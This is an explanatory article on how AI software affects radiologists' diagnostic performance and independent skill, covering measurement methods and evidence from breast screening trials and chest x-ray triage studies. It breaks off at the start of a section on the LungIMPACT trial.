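# How radiologists rely on AI, and whether using it improves their own diagnostic skill

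## What does AI show a radiologist, and how can its effect on skill be measured?

Radiologists are doctors who diagnose disease from medical images such as x-rays, ultrasound and CT scans. Many now use artificial intelligence (AI), software trained on large collections of past images to sort new ones, mark suspicious areas or suggest a diagnosis. AI has spread further in radiology than in any other field of medicine. By early 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, had cleared about 1,400 AI-enabled products, roughly three-quarters of them for radiology, according to Knowable Magazine.

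AI software can change how well doctors diagnose both with and without it, and the two effects can differ. Aided reading means interpreting an image with AI output available, and unaided reading means interpreting it without that output. Independent skill is how well a doctor performs in unaided reading, including after a period of using AI. A study can show a large improvement in aided reading but leave independent skill unknown, as most studies do.

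### Reading a chest x-ray and a mammogram

A chest x-ray flattens a three-dimensional body into one picture. Ribs, heart, blood vessels and diaphragm overlap the lungs and can hide a small tumour. Textbooks therefore teach a fixed order of inspection. In *Systematic viewing in radiology*, Kok, Jarodzka and colleagues (2015) taught students to start with the windpipe, then check the roots of the lungs, the lung lining and diaphragm, the outline of the heart, the lungs themselves, and finally soft tissue and bone.

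Experienced radiologists search faster and less exhaustively than that list suggests. Kok and colleagues tracked the eyes of nine radiologists and eleven medical students as they read five normal chest x-rays. The radiologists took about 18 seconds per image and looked at half of it, while the students took 40 seconds and looked at 63%. The radiologists also correctly called more of the images normal (91% against 75%), though with so few people the difference could be chance. When the same team trained other students to follow the fixed order, they did no better than students told to look at whatever caught their attention. Much of the skill seems to be knowing what normal looks like, which a checklist does not teach.

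The radiologist then writes a report, recommending urgent investigation of a suspected cancer or a less urgent follow-up, noting a harmless finding, or describing the image as normal. Even good readers miss cancers on chest x-rays. *The diagnostic performance of chest radiographs for lung malignancy*, a review of studies in primary care, supports an earlier estimate that the x-rays detect 77 to 80% of lung cancers in patients with symptoms.

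A mammogram is an x-ray of the breast. Screening programmes regularly offer it to women who have no symptoms, every three years in England and every two in the Netherlands. It includes two views of each breast, one from above and one at an angle from the side. The reader looks for masses, calcifications (specks of calcium), tissue in one breast that has no match in the other, and places where the normal structure looks pulled out of shape.

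Nearly all of these women are healthy, so the decision at this stage is only whether to recall a woman or let her wait for her next routine screen. A recall is a request to come back for more tests, such as extra views, an ultrasound or a biopsy, not a diagnosis. *The dilemma of recalling well-circumscribed masses in a screening population* reports that Dutch readers recalled about 24 of every 1,000 women in 2019. About half of those recalls were for low-suspicion findings, and nine in ten of the women recalled for such findings had no cancer. Needless recalls cause anxiety, cost money and make some women less likely to attend next time.

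In Dutch programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram without knowing each other's opinion. In England, *Breast screening* (2016), arbitration guidance that has since been withdrawn, left disagreements between readers to a single arbitrator or a small panel.

Radiologists in many countries record what they see in the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS), a shared vocabulary and numbered scale from the American College of Radiology. The categories below follow the American Cancer Society's *Understanding Your Mammogram Report* and the review by Kaplan and Aydemir (2026), *How Does ACR BI-RADS® v2025 Change the Radiologist's Approach?*

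| Category | Meaning | Chance of cancer | Usual next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Incomplete, something is unclear | Not yet assessed | More images, or comparison with old ones |
| 1 | Negative | Essentially none | Routine screening |
| 2 | Benign finding | Essentially none | Routine screening |
| 3 | Probably benign | At most 2% | Repeat imaging, often at six months |
| 4A | Low suspicion | Over 2%, up to 10% | Biopsy |
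| 4B | Moderate suspicion | Over 10%, up to 50% | Biopsy |
| 4C | High suspicion | Over 50%, under 95% | Biopsy |
| 5 | Highly suggestive of cancer | At least 95% | Biopsy |
| 6 | Cancer that a biopsy has already proved | Certain | Treatment |

Countries use the category numbers differently. Kaplan and Aydemir note that category 3 does not belong in screening at all, because a radiologist should assign it only after a full work-up. Dutch screeners recall women in categories 0, 4 and 5. British readers use a different scale from 1 to 5, on which a 3 means "indeterminate" and leads to a recall, so it is not equivalent to a 3 in an American study.

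### What the software puts on the screen

Some AI is used for triage, before any doctor has looked at the images. It determines which images doctors read first, how many people read each one, or whether anyone reads it at all. A radiologist may then see only a reordered worklist, without the AI's assessment of any particular spot.

Other products give the radiologist findings about the image itself. Computer-aided detection (CAD), which includes both older rule-based programs and newer AI ones, marks suspicious areas. In second-reader use, the doctor reads the image first and sees the marks afterwards. In concurrent use, the marks are on the screen from the start. The difference matters for research as well as for patients, because only second-reader use leaves a record of what the doctor thought before seeing the marks. AI output can also be shown only on request. In *Upskilling or deskilling?*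 (Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues, 2025), eight residents (doctors in specialist training) graded lung damage on 150 chest x-rays of COVID-19 patients with no AI, with AI on demand, and with AI built into the display. The software can also replace one of the two radiologists in double reading, which *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* simulated with AI as the first reader and a radiologist as the second.

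AI may show a radiologist a score, a mark or text. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2025) tested a commercial program that scores each suspicious spot from 0 to 100. Its developer recommends recall for scores of 10 or higher. A mark can be a circle, an outline or a coloured heat map. Text ranges from a one-word diagnosis to a draft of the whole report.

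Scores are easy to misread. In an experiment reported in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026), high-school students judged knee x-rays with an AI that displayed its "confidence". A value near 0% meant that the case was on the program's dividing line, but a student could easily have taken it to mean that the AI was almost certainly wrong.

The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), guidance for manufacturers of detection software, says that performance can be affected by when the output appears, the shape and number of the marks, and what the user knows about the program. Reading "with AI" therefore covers many different conditions, and a result from one may not hold for another.

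### Counting hits, misses and false alarms

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the reader correctly flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom the reader correctly clears. Take 1,000 chest x-rays, 20 of them from patients with lung cancer, and a reader with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity:

- Of the 20 patients with cancer, the reader finds 16 and misses 4.
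- Of the 980 without it, the reader clears 931 and raises 49 false alarms.

So 65 patients get a worrying report, and about a quarter of them have cancer. The false alarms outnumber the cancers because most of the patients are healthy. If only 5 of the 1,000 had cancer, the same reader would find 4 and raise about 50 false alarms, and 7% of the worrying reports would be right.

Accuracy, the percentage of all cases called correctly, is a poor measure of skill here. The reader above is right on 947 of 1,000 images, but someone who called every image normal without looking would be right on 980.

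Now suppose an AI raises the reader's sensitivity to 90% and lowers specificity to 93%. The reader then finds 2 more cancers and raises about 20 more false alarms. That may or may not be worthwhile, but it isn't the same as getting better at telling cancer from non-cancer, because a reader can produce the same kind of shift just by becoming more nervous about missing a cancer.

Researchers separate the two with the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. They vary the level of suspicion at which a case counts as positive and plot sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at each level. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen case with cancer gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen case without, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

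Taib and colleagues' data illustrate both ideas. They compared the program with 1,258 British screening readers on 1,200 breasts. Lunit, which makes the program, funded the study but had no part in producing it. With the recall threshold at 10, the AI had 88.7% sensitivity and 87.4% specificity. With the threshold at 4.5, sensitivity rose to 92.1% and specificity fell to 79.2%, the readers' average. The software was the same at both thresholds, and so was its AUC of 0.942, compared with an average of 0.878 for the readers. When Taib and colleagues also required the mark to sit on the actual tumour, the AUC fell to 0.929 for the AI and 0.851 for the readers. Some of the apparent successes had identified the right breast but marked the wrong place, and a doctor who trusts a misplaced mark may biopsy the wrong spot.

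Screening programmes cannot compute sensitivity immediately, because nobody yet knows which of the cleared women have cancer. In the meantime, they use other measures, such as the cancer detection rate, which is the number of cancers found per 1,000 examinations. This rate is quick to measure but does not count missed cancers. It can also rise because screening finds more cancers that would never have caused harm. Kaplan and Aydemir cite an estimate that these make up about 15% of the cancers found by screening women aged 50 to 74 every two years.

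Missed cancers show up later as interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds in women whose last screen was normal. England's guidance, *Breast screening*, last updated in 2024, gives about 9 cancers found at screening and 3 interval cancers for every 1,000 women screened. Counting every interval cancer as a miss puts the programme's sensitivity at 9 out of 12, or 75%. This understates the readers' performance, because about 80% of interval cancers are invisible on the earlier mammogram and another 13% are too subtle for most readers. Most readers would have caught only the remaining 7%, or roughly two cancers for every 10,000 women screened.

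### The four measurements

Measuring how AI affects a doctor's own skill requires four measurements: the doctor unaided before using AI, the doctor aided, the AI alone, and the doctor unaided again afterwards. The following example uses invented numbers to show why the last measurement is necessary. The percentages are sensitivity, and specificity is assumed to stay constant.

| | Unaided before | Aided | Unaided afterwards |
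|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | 70% | 80% | 75% |
| No learning | 70% | 80% | 70% |
| Deskilling | 70% | 80% | 65% |

The three doctors perform identically with the AI and differ only when it is switched off. Without it, the first keeps half of the gain, the second returns to their original skill level, and the third is less skilled than when they started, which is what deskilling means.

The AI's score on its own helps explain a doctor's score when using it. If the AI alone scores 85%, a doctor who scores 80% with its help has probably been rejecting good advice. If the AI alone scores 75%, the same 80% means that the doctor and the AI are catching different cancers and together score higher than either does alone.

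Even four measurements can be misleading without a comparison group, because doctors who read several hundred images improve a little from practice, with or without AI. If trainees working with AI stay at 70% over a year while trainees without it improve from 70% to 78%, the AI group has failed to acquire a skill because the AI did the work from the start. This is called never-skilling, and it differs from deskilling because the trainees haven't lost any skill they had. Without the comparison group, the result would appear only in the row marked "no learning".

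Most studies take only the first two or three measurements. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews AI and clinical reasoning through nine key studies, and only one of them, on colonoscopy, tested doctors unaided after a period with AI. Sánchez chose the studies by hand, so this count is only a rough indication of how common such tests are. *Modern artificial intelligence and large language models in graduate medical education* summarises an exception in radiology, a French experiment with eight residents reading chest x-rays.

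### Which study can show what

The most common design is the reader study, in which doctors interpret a fixed set of past cases whose true diagnoses the researchers know. Ideally, every doctor reads every case both with and without AI, so that differences between doctors or cases are not mistaken for an effect of the AI.

In a test of second-reader software, the doctor can record an opinion, see the AI output and immediately revise the opinion. The FDA points to two weaknesses in this design. The aided reading includes extra time on the case, which might help by itself. Doctors who expect help may also put less effort into the unaided reading, which makes the AI look better than it is. One remedy is to withhold the AI on a random portion of cases and reveal which ones only after the doctor has committed to an answer.

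Studies of concurrent use usually have a crossover design. Each doctor reads half of the cases with AI and half without, then swaps the halves in a later session. A washout period separates the sessions so that doctors forget the images. The FDA recommends at least four weeks.

A crossover design works well for comparing aided with unaided reading, but it is awkward for measuring skill. The washout period between sessions is meant to make readers forget particular images, and it cannot undo a habit they have learned. If using AI in the first session changed how a doctor reads unaided in the second, the standard analysis would treat that change as a nuisance. Researchers can look for it by comparing the unaided readings of people who had the AI first with those of people who had it second. Baltay and colleagues made a comparison of this kind and detected no carry-over, but their students had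 worked with the AI on just 50 images, which is hardly enough to change how anyone reads.

Cancer is rare, so a reader study on ordinary screening images would need thousands of cases to include a useful number of tumours. Researchers therefore enrich the test set with cancers, which made up 27% of the breasts in Taib and colleagues' set. Readers who sense that cancers are common start to call more of them. The average reader in that study had a specificity of 79.2%, which would mean recalling about one healthy breast in five. Sánchez reports a specificity of 98.5% in a large Swedish screening trial. The figures also differ because the British set consisted of difficult cases and the Swedish comparison arm used double reading, but a percentage from an enriched test still can't be assumed to hold in a clinic. Comparing aided and unaided reading on the same set is safer, although enrichment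 can still affect the result.

Some experimenters also deliberately include AI errors in the test set, so that there are enough of them to show what doctors do when the AI is wrong. Baltay and colleagues set the number of wrong answers at 15 out of 50. Such a study can measure how often people follow a bad suggestion once they see one, but not how often they would see one at work. For estimating a product's benefit, the FDA is clearly right to advise manufacturers against choosing cases by how their own software performed on them. Readers in a laboratory also know that no patient depends on their answer.

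Randomized trials deal with that last problem. The Swedish trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or standard double reading, then followed them for interval cancers. A difference between the groups is good evidence of how AI-supported screening affects women. But the trial did not randomize radiologists, and its main outcomes did not include testing them without AI, so it is not evidence about their independent skill. A trial of skill would randomly assign radiologists to work with or without AI for months, then test them all without AI on the same new cases. Comparing doctors before and after a hospital introduces AI is far cheaper, but staff, patients and workload may change over the same months.

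### Keeping the AI out of the answer key

Every percentage so far depends on knowing who really had the disease. Researchers determine this using a reference standard. For breast cancer, the standard can be fairly solid. Taib and colleagues used laboratory examination of tissue for the cancers and a normal follow-up at three years for the rest. For many findings on a chest x-ray, there is no tissue sample, so the reference standard is the opinion of a panel of radiologists.

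If that panel sees the AI's output, the test becomes partly circular. Suppose 20 patients have tumours and the AI finds 16. The panel relies on the AI and overlooks two of the remaining four, so the answer key lists only 18 tumours. The AI's measured sensitivity rises from 80% to 89%, although the software hasn't changed. A radiologist who spots all 20 tumours is now marked as having raised two false alarms, while one who simply agrees with the AI isn't penalised for missing those two.

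The same thing can happen without a panel. If only patients flagged by the AI or by a doctor go on to further tests, a patient whose cancer both missed is recorded as healthy. Researchers can catch these missed cancers by later checking the cleared patients against a cancer registry. Only seven of the 13 breast-screening studies in the 2026 review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* did so.

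Baltay and colleagues measured how much the choice of answer key can affect the apparent benefit of AI. In their study, 51 students judged 50 knee x-rays for arthritis, with and without an AI trained on labels from a public image collection. Scored against that collection's labels, the students' accuracy rose from 60.4% to 65.3% with the AI, a statistically significant gain. Three doctors (one radiologist and two residents) then graded the images without seeing the old labels or the AI's answers, and judged 23 of them too ambiguous to call. On the other 27, accuracy rose from 78.4% to 80.8%, which was not statistically significant in the main analysis. Most of the original gain had come from the ambiguous images, where the AI had steered students towards the collection's label.

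The doctors agreed with one another rather poorly, so their grades are not clearly closer to the truth than those in the other answer key. Teenagers judging knee images are also very different from radiologists judging lung images. Still, the conclusion about the AI changed with the answer key, even though the students' decisions were the same.

Labels that the AI helped to set pose the greatest danger in the final measurement of skill. A doctor who has spent months with a faulty AI may have picked up its mistakes, which is known as mis-skilling. If a study scores that doctor's unaided reading against labels that the same AI helped to set, it will count those mistakes as correct answers, and mis-skilling will show up in the results as learning. In England, reviewers of interval cancers must judge the old mammogram before they see the images taken at diagnosis, which guards against a similar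 problem. A panel setting the reference standard for an AI study needs the same protection from the AI's output.

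## Do radiologists find more breast cancers when AI assists them?

American radiologists had computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammograms more than twenty years before anyone tested modern AI screening in a randomized trial. The FDA approved the first CAD product for mammography in 1998, but hardly anyone used it at first. In 2002, Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, raised its payment for mammograms read with CAD. By 2008, radiologists were using CAD on 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms, according to Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*. They put the cost of CAD at over $400 million a year.

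The early studies that favoured computer-aided detection (CAD) were done in laboratories and measured how many cancers the software could mark on selected images. In 2007, Fenton and colleagues published a much larger study of ordinary practice, which followed 43 facilities in three states from 1998 to 2002. Seven of them adopted CAD during that time. At those seven, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and biopsies rose by about a fifth. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but the CAD period included only 156 women with cancer, so the rise could easily be due to chance. The number of cancers found per 1,000 mammograms barely changed (4.15 before, 4.20 after). The radiologists seem mostly to have become more willing to recall women. A later analysis of 1.6 million mammograms, summarised in NEJM Clinician, also found slightly more recalls with CAD and no change in sensitivity.

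These results may partly reflect that the radiologists were still learning to use CAD and that many of the images were on film. Lehman and colleagues addressed both limitations by comparing about 496,000 digital mammograms read with CAD and 130,000 read without it, from 2003 to 2009. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD (95% confidence interval 83.6 to 86.9) and 87.3% without (84.5 to 89.7). A confidence interval is roughly the range of true values that fit the data. Specificity and the cancer detection rate (4.1 per 1,000) were almost the same in both groups. Excluding each radiologist's first year with CAD did not change the results.

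Lehman and colleagues also looked separately at 107 radiologists who had read some mammograms with CAD and some without. They caught 89.6% of cancers without CAD (86.0 to 93.1) and 83.3% with it (81.0 to 85.6). One possible reason is that CAD leaves some cancers unmarked, and in an earlier reader study, radiologists were less likely to call a visible tumour abnormal if the software had not marked it.

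Lehman and colleagues rightly advise caution about this subgroup result. Clinics may have used CAD more on difficult mammograms, and the unaided figure is based on far fewer images (46,000 against 338,000). Even if the loss is real, it happened while CAD was on, so the comparison cannot show whether using CAD had made these radiologists worse at unaided reading.

CAD also produced many false marks. On the most optimistic estimate, it would help find one more cancer for every 1,000 women screened, and radiologists would have to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false marks to find it. Newer programs produce far fewer. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.12 false marks per examination from a recent Google program, compared with 1.59 from CAD in an earlier British study. The failure of CAD is therefore weak evidence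 against modern AI, though it is a good reason to distrust laboratory results.

### How the MASAI trial used a risk score

The strongest evidence for modern AI comes from the Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, called Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI). Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, describe how it worked. After each woman's mammogram, a computer randomly assigned her to standard double reading or to AI-supported reading with a commercial program called Transpara. AI-supported reading went like this:

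1. The program gives the examination a risk score from 1 to 10. The scale is set so that about a tenth of examinations get each score.
2. One radiologist reads the examinations that score 1 to 9. Two radiologists read those that score 10.
3. The readers can see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marks suspicious spots, but the marks stay hidden until the reader turns them on at the end of the reading.
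4. The program labels the riskiest 1% as extra-high risk. Readers have instructions to recall these women unless the finding is an obvious false alarm.
5. The reader clears the woman, recalls her, or refers a difficult case to a meeting where two radiologists decide together.

This combines triage, concurrent use of the score and second-reader use of the marks. Readers in the control group could refer difficult cases to the same kind of meeting.

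Hernström and colleagues reported detection, recalls and workload. The interval cancers took another two years to emerge. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports those, along with sensitivity and specificity. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals.

| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading | Comparison |
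|---|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 | |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 (5.7 to 7.1) | 5.0 (4.4 to 5.6) | Ratio 1.29 (1.09 to 1.51) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 | Ratio 1.08 (0.99 to 1.17) |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 | Ratio 1.01 (0.91 to 1.11) |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 (1.23 to 1.92) | 1.76 (1.42 to 2.15) | Ratio 0.88 (0.65 to 1.18) |
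| Sensitivity | 80.5% (76.4 to 84.2) | 73.8% (68.9 to 78.3) | p = 0.031 |
| Specificity | 98.5% (98.4 to 98.6) | 98.5% (98.4 to 98.6) | p = 0.88 |
| Individual readings | 61,248 | 109,692 | 44.2% fewer |

Radiologists found 76 more cancers in the AI-assisted screening group than in the group screened without AI, with only seven more false alarms and a little over half as much reading.

Interval cancers were the trial's main outcome, and the researchers had decided in advance to accept AI-supported reading if it raised their rate by less than 20%. The data rule out an increase of more than about 18%, so AI-supported reading met that standard, but they don't establish that it reduced interval cancers.

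Radiologists using AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the extra cancers probably would not have caused symptoms before the next screen. Some would have been found at that screen, and others might never have caused harm. All of them raise the measured sensitivity, which would have been about 78% in the AI group even if the interval-cancer rate had not fallen.

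The types of extra cancer found are somewhat reassuring. Most were small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes. Radiologists using AI also found more in situ cancers, which are still confined to where they started (68, against 45 without AI), but they did not find more of the lowest-grade ones, which are the most likely to be harmless. As Sánchez points out, the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

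### Why the trial cannot measure a radiologist's skill

MASAI compared two ways of organising screening that differed in several respects. The AI group had fewer readers, a score that readers saw before they looked, marks at the end, and an instruction to recall the riskiest 1%. The marks may have helped radiologists see tumours they would have missed, or they may have done nothing, and radiologists simply looked harder at examinations that scored 10. The trial can't distinguish between these explanations because no group had the score without the marks. The 80.5% sensitivity is for the whole arrangement, not for individual readers.

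The way the trial assigned radiologists makes lasting changes in skill even harder to detect. Before each session, the radiologist rolled a die to decide whether to read for the control group (1, 2 or 3) or with AI (4, 5 or 6). The same pool of 16 radiologists therefore read for both groups, which was a sensible way to keep the better readers from being concentrated in one. But if months of seeing the AI's marks had made them sharper or lazier, they would have carried that change into their control sessions, and comparing the two groups would not have revealed it.

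### Two American studies with different results

In the United States, a single radiologist usually reads each mammogram. Emily Ambinder and colleagues at Johns Hopkins Medicine studied what happened when their hospital system gave its radiologists a slightly later version of Transpara than the Swedish one. They compared 21,630 screening mammograms from 2022 and 2023 with 24,520 from after the change. All were tomosynthesis examinations, which show the breast as a stack of thin slices. Allegretto reports in *AI-mammography leads to no significant benefits in single-reader study* that the recall rate went from 12.3% to 12.8% (p = 0.13) and the cancer detection rate from 6.7 to 7.0 per 1,000 (p = 0.69).

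Four months later, McCabe and colleagues reported a clear gain with a different product. *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists* (Hall, 2026) describes their study of 60 general radiologists, who read all kinds of images, and 35 breast imaging specialists. Without AI, the general radiologists found 3.76 cancers per 1,000 mammograms. With it, they found 4.99, about as many as the specialists did with AI (4.76), but they also recalled more women (10.4%, up from 9.06%). The specialists' detection rate did not change significantly. The study had no data on missed or interval cancers. McCabe works for DeepHealth, which makes the software.

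### What could explain the difference?

The Johns Hopkins result may not differ from the Swedish one. The published rates imply about 145 cancers detected before AI and 171 after, and a detection-rate ratio of 1.04, with a rough 95% confidence interval of 0.83 to 1.30. The ratio in MASAI, the Swedish trial, was 1.29. The Johns Hopkins data are therefore consistent with no change in detection, a modest drop, or (only just) a gain as large as Sweden's.

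Before-and-after comparisons can also be unreliable. *Early Results of Using AI in Mammography Screening for Breast Cancer* (Sandler Rahat, Friehmann and colleagues, 2025), an audit at an Israeli hospital, reports that overall detection rose from 6.2 per 1,000 in 2019 to 9.3 in 2021, the first year with AI. Among women aged 50 to 74, the group that Israel invites for screening, it fell from 3.2 to 1.8, though the 2021 figure is based on only nine cancers. About half of the mammograms were diagnostic rather than screening, the hospital had changed its record systems and some of its staff, and nobody knew how often the radiologists had looked at the AI's output. The audit is therefore weak evidence for or against AI. Some of the same doubts apply to the study by McCabe and colleagues, which also compared AI with a baseline of standard care.

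Taken literally, the explanation that AI helps in double reading but not in single reading doesn't fit MASAI's result. MASAI's control group had two radiologists read each mammogram, which should be harder to beat than one. If AI with mostly one reader can outperform two readers, adding AI to a single reader should help even more.

What people do with the AI's warnings may matter more. In Sweden, a second radiologist looked at the riskiest tenth of examinations, and radiologists needed a good reason not to recall the riskiest 1%. In the workflow that McCabe and colleagues studied, a breast specialist looked again at any mammogram that the AI found suspicious but the first radiologist had cleared, a step called "Safeguard Review". Some of the general radiologists' apparent gain may therefore have come from the specialists. Johns Hopkins had neither safeguard, and one radiologist made the decision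 with the AI's output as advice. Detection rose in the two programmes that sent the AI's most suspicious cases to another person, but that is only a pattern across three studies. It also can't be the whole explanation, because the specialists in McCabe and colleagues' study apparently worked under the same safeguard and did not improve.

Another possibility is that the Johns Hopkins radiologists had little to gain from AI. They were recalling about one woman in eight, compared with one in fifty in Sweden, and a reader who recalls that many women will already catch most of what the software could point out. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* (Ambinder, Paulbeck and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial check in largely the same patients. With AI available, the radiologists found 187 cancers, and 18 more were diagnosed within a year.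 The AI had marked the right spot in only three of those 18, so following every correct mark would have added three cancers in more than 24,000 mammograms. The data cannot show how many of the 187 the radiologists would have missed without AI.

The ten Johns Hopkins readers were also all specialists with extra training in breast imaging, and their result matches that of the specialists in the study by McCabe and colleagues. Years of experience do not seem to explain the specialists' result, since the general radiologists in that study had more (a median of 19, against 11 for the specialists). Specialist skill may explain why the two American studies differ, but it doesn't explain why the Swedish readers in MASAI did so well. They were breast radiologists too, and most of them read over 5,000 screening examinations a year. The low recall rate and the rules for high-risk cases seem more likely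 reasons for their result.

### Gains by experience in Singapore

A reader study can compare experience levels more directly because everyone reads the same images. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* (2025), Goh, Du and colleagues recruited 17 radiologists at a Singapore hospital: nine junior residents, four senior residents and four consultants. Each read mammograms from 500 women, half of whom had cancer. They first read them without AI over six weeks, waited a month, then read them again with AI that gave risk scores and a heat map.

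| Readers | Sensitivity unaided | Sensitivity aided | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior residents | 56.9% | 61.6% | 4.7 points (1.9 to 7.1) |
| Senior residents | 55.4% | 64.1% | 8.7 points (4.5 to 13) |
| Consultants | 68.5% | 70.5% | 2.0 points (−1.9 to 6.4) |

Specificity did not fall in any group, so the residents were not just recalling more women. They also read faster with AI, and the juniors saved about 20 seconds per case. Even with AI, the residents found fewer cancers than the consultants did without it.

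Two things weaken the result. The improvement in AUC, the study's main measure, was small and not statistically significant for either group of residents (0.008 for juniors and 0.027 for seniors). Also, the radiologists always read the mammograms without AI first. By the time they used AI, they had already practised on 500 mammograms, including the same ones, and residents probably had more to gain from practice than consultants did. A crossover design would have helped to separate the effect of practice from that of AI, but Goh and colleagues say they couldn't use one for logistical reasons.

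The study did not include a third reading without AI, so it cannot show whether the residents learned anything lasting. They also used the AI rather inefficiently, since it had an AUC of 0.93 alone, while neither group of residents got above 0.9 with its help.

### When arbitrators overrule the AI

Warren and colleagues examined how such losses happen. The team, which included Google staff, used past mammograms from 50,000 women at two London screening centres. They kept the first reader's original decision and replaced the second reader's with that of Google's AI program. Then 22 human readers, working in pairs, arbitrated the cases that needed it, both for this arrangement and for the original pair of human readers. The women's records for the next 39 months showed who was later found to have cancer.

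Before arbitration, the AI seemed likely to catch many cancers early. The table shows how many cancers at least one of the two readers flagged, and how many the arbitrators then recalled.

| When the cancer originally came to light | Two humans, before arbitration | Human and AI, before arbitration | Two humans, after arbitration | Human and AI, after arbitration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At this screen | 100% | 99.1% | 92.6% | 92.3% |
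| Between screens | 15.4% | 32.4% | 5.9% | 8.8% |
| At the next screen | 12.8% | 34.0% | 5.5% | 8.1% |

Arbitrators dismissed most of the AI's early warnings. Counting all three kinds of cancer, final sensitivity was 49.2% with AI and 48.0% with two humans, a difference of 1.2 points (95% confidence interval −0.7 to 3.2). Both figures look low because they include cancers that surfaced up to three years later. Specificity was 96.8% with AI and 96.5% without.

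In all, the arbitrators chose not to recall 93 women with cancer whom the AI had flagged. Of those cancers, 28 were found between screens and 52 at the next screen, so most were hard cases that the original readers had also missed. Experts had recorded the tumour's position for 84 of the women. The AI had marked only the tumour in 24 of them, and the tumour along with other spots in another 20. In four women with more than one tumour, it had marked one of the tumours. In the remaining 36 it had marked the wrong place, so an arbitrator who saw no cancer there was reading the image correctly.

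Older mammograms also played a part. Three-quarters of the 93 women had earlier images available, compared with half of all the cases that went to arbitration with AI. The program does not use earlier images, but radiologists do, and a spot that looks the same as it did three years ago reassures them, sometimes falsely.

On average, the arbitrators' scepticism was reasonable rather than a sign of automation neglect (giving the AI less weight than it deserved), even though it prevented nearly all of the early detection. Of the women whom the AI flagged and the arbitrators cleared, 2,307 did not have cancer and only about one in 26 did. Recalling all of them would have meant about 25 needless recalls for each cancer, in a programme where roughly one recall in five finds one. The arbitrators also had little to go on, because the AI drew boxes without showing how suspicious each one was.

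The arrangement reduced human screen readings by 46%, after allowing for women whose images the program could not handle. But arbitration increased from 3.9% to 9.4% of cases at one centre and from 11.3% to 13.8% at the other. Warren and colleagues estimate that total reading time would fall by 36% and 44% at the two centres, if an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading.

### Leaving low-risk mammograms to the AI

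In MASAI, a radiologist still looked at every mammogram. A programme could save more work by letting the AI clear low-risk mammograms alone. Allegretto mentions a prospective European study, published in March 2026, which concluded that this may be safe and effective. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian analysis by Moshina and colleagues of 30,724 tomosynthesis examinations that radiologists had already read. If radiologists had read only the examinations that the AI ranked as high-risk, human reading would have fallen by about 70%, and the programme would have missed 2.7% of the cancers it found at screening.

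The Johns Hopkins figures illustrate the trade-off in a country that recalls many more women. The AI rated 61.3% of the mammograms there as low-risk. Radiologists recalled 8.5% of those women anyway, nearly 1,300 in all, and found eight cancers, six of them invasive. Leaving that group to the AI would have spared well over 1,200 healthy women a recall, but it would also have missed those eight cancers, about 5% of all the cancers that the radiologists found. That is some 160 false alarms avoided for each cancer missed, and people will reasonably disagree about whether the trade-off is acceptable.

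Triage of this kind would also change the mix of mammograms radiologists read. At Johns Hopkins, removing the low-risk group would have raised the number of detected cancers per 1,000 mammograms read from about 7 to 17. Radiologists might become more willing to recall patients, as they tend to be when reading test sets with many cancers. Trainees would see far fewer of the mammograms that teach them what normal looks like. These are guesses about the effect on independent skill, because the triage studies measured only workload and cancers.

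AI can also recheck mammograms that radiologists have already called normal or benign, as in a French study by Tourasse and colleagues that Yao and Chae describe. This doesn't reduce radiologists' initial reading, but they keep practising on the full range of mammograms and make their first judgement without AI.

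## Does AI help with chest x-ray triage and lung-cancer detection?

In breast screening, triage mostly determines how many people read a mammogram, but with chest x-rays, hospitals often use it to decide which image a radiologist reads first. Reading an x-ray sooner helps the patient only if the hospital acts on the earlier report. Many triage products also mark the image, which can change what the reader decides. If a trial switches the whole product on or off, its results can't show whether the queueing or the marks made the difference. The largest randomized trial of chest x-ray triage switched only the queueing on and off.

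### What the LungIMPACT trial changed

*AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of this trial, called LungIMPACT. It ran from July 2023 to December 2024 at five NHS trusts, which run public hospitals in England, and covered 93,326 chest x-rays requested by family doctors. qXR, a program from the Indian company Qure.ai, analysed every image as soon as it was taken.

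On randomly chosen weekdays, the program also sent an alert to the worklist for each x-ray it suspected was abnormal, so that staff could report it immediately. Radiologists or reporting radiographers (x-ray staff who also interpret images) wrote the reports, and they could see the AI's marks and labels on days with and without alerts.

The times below are medians, measured from the x-ray to each step. The ratios compare geometric means, which a few very long waits distort less than they would an ordinary average.

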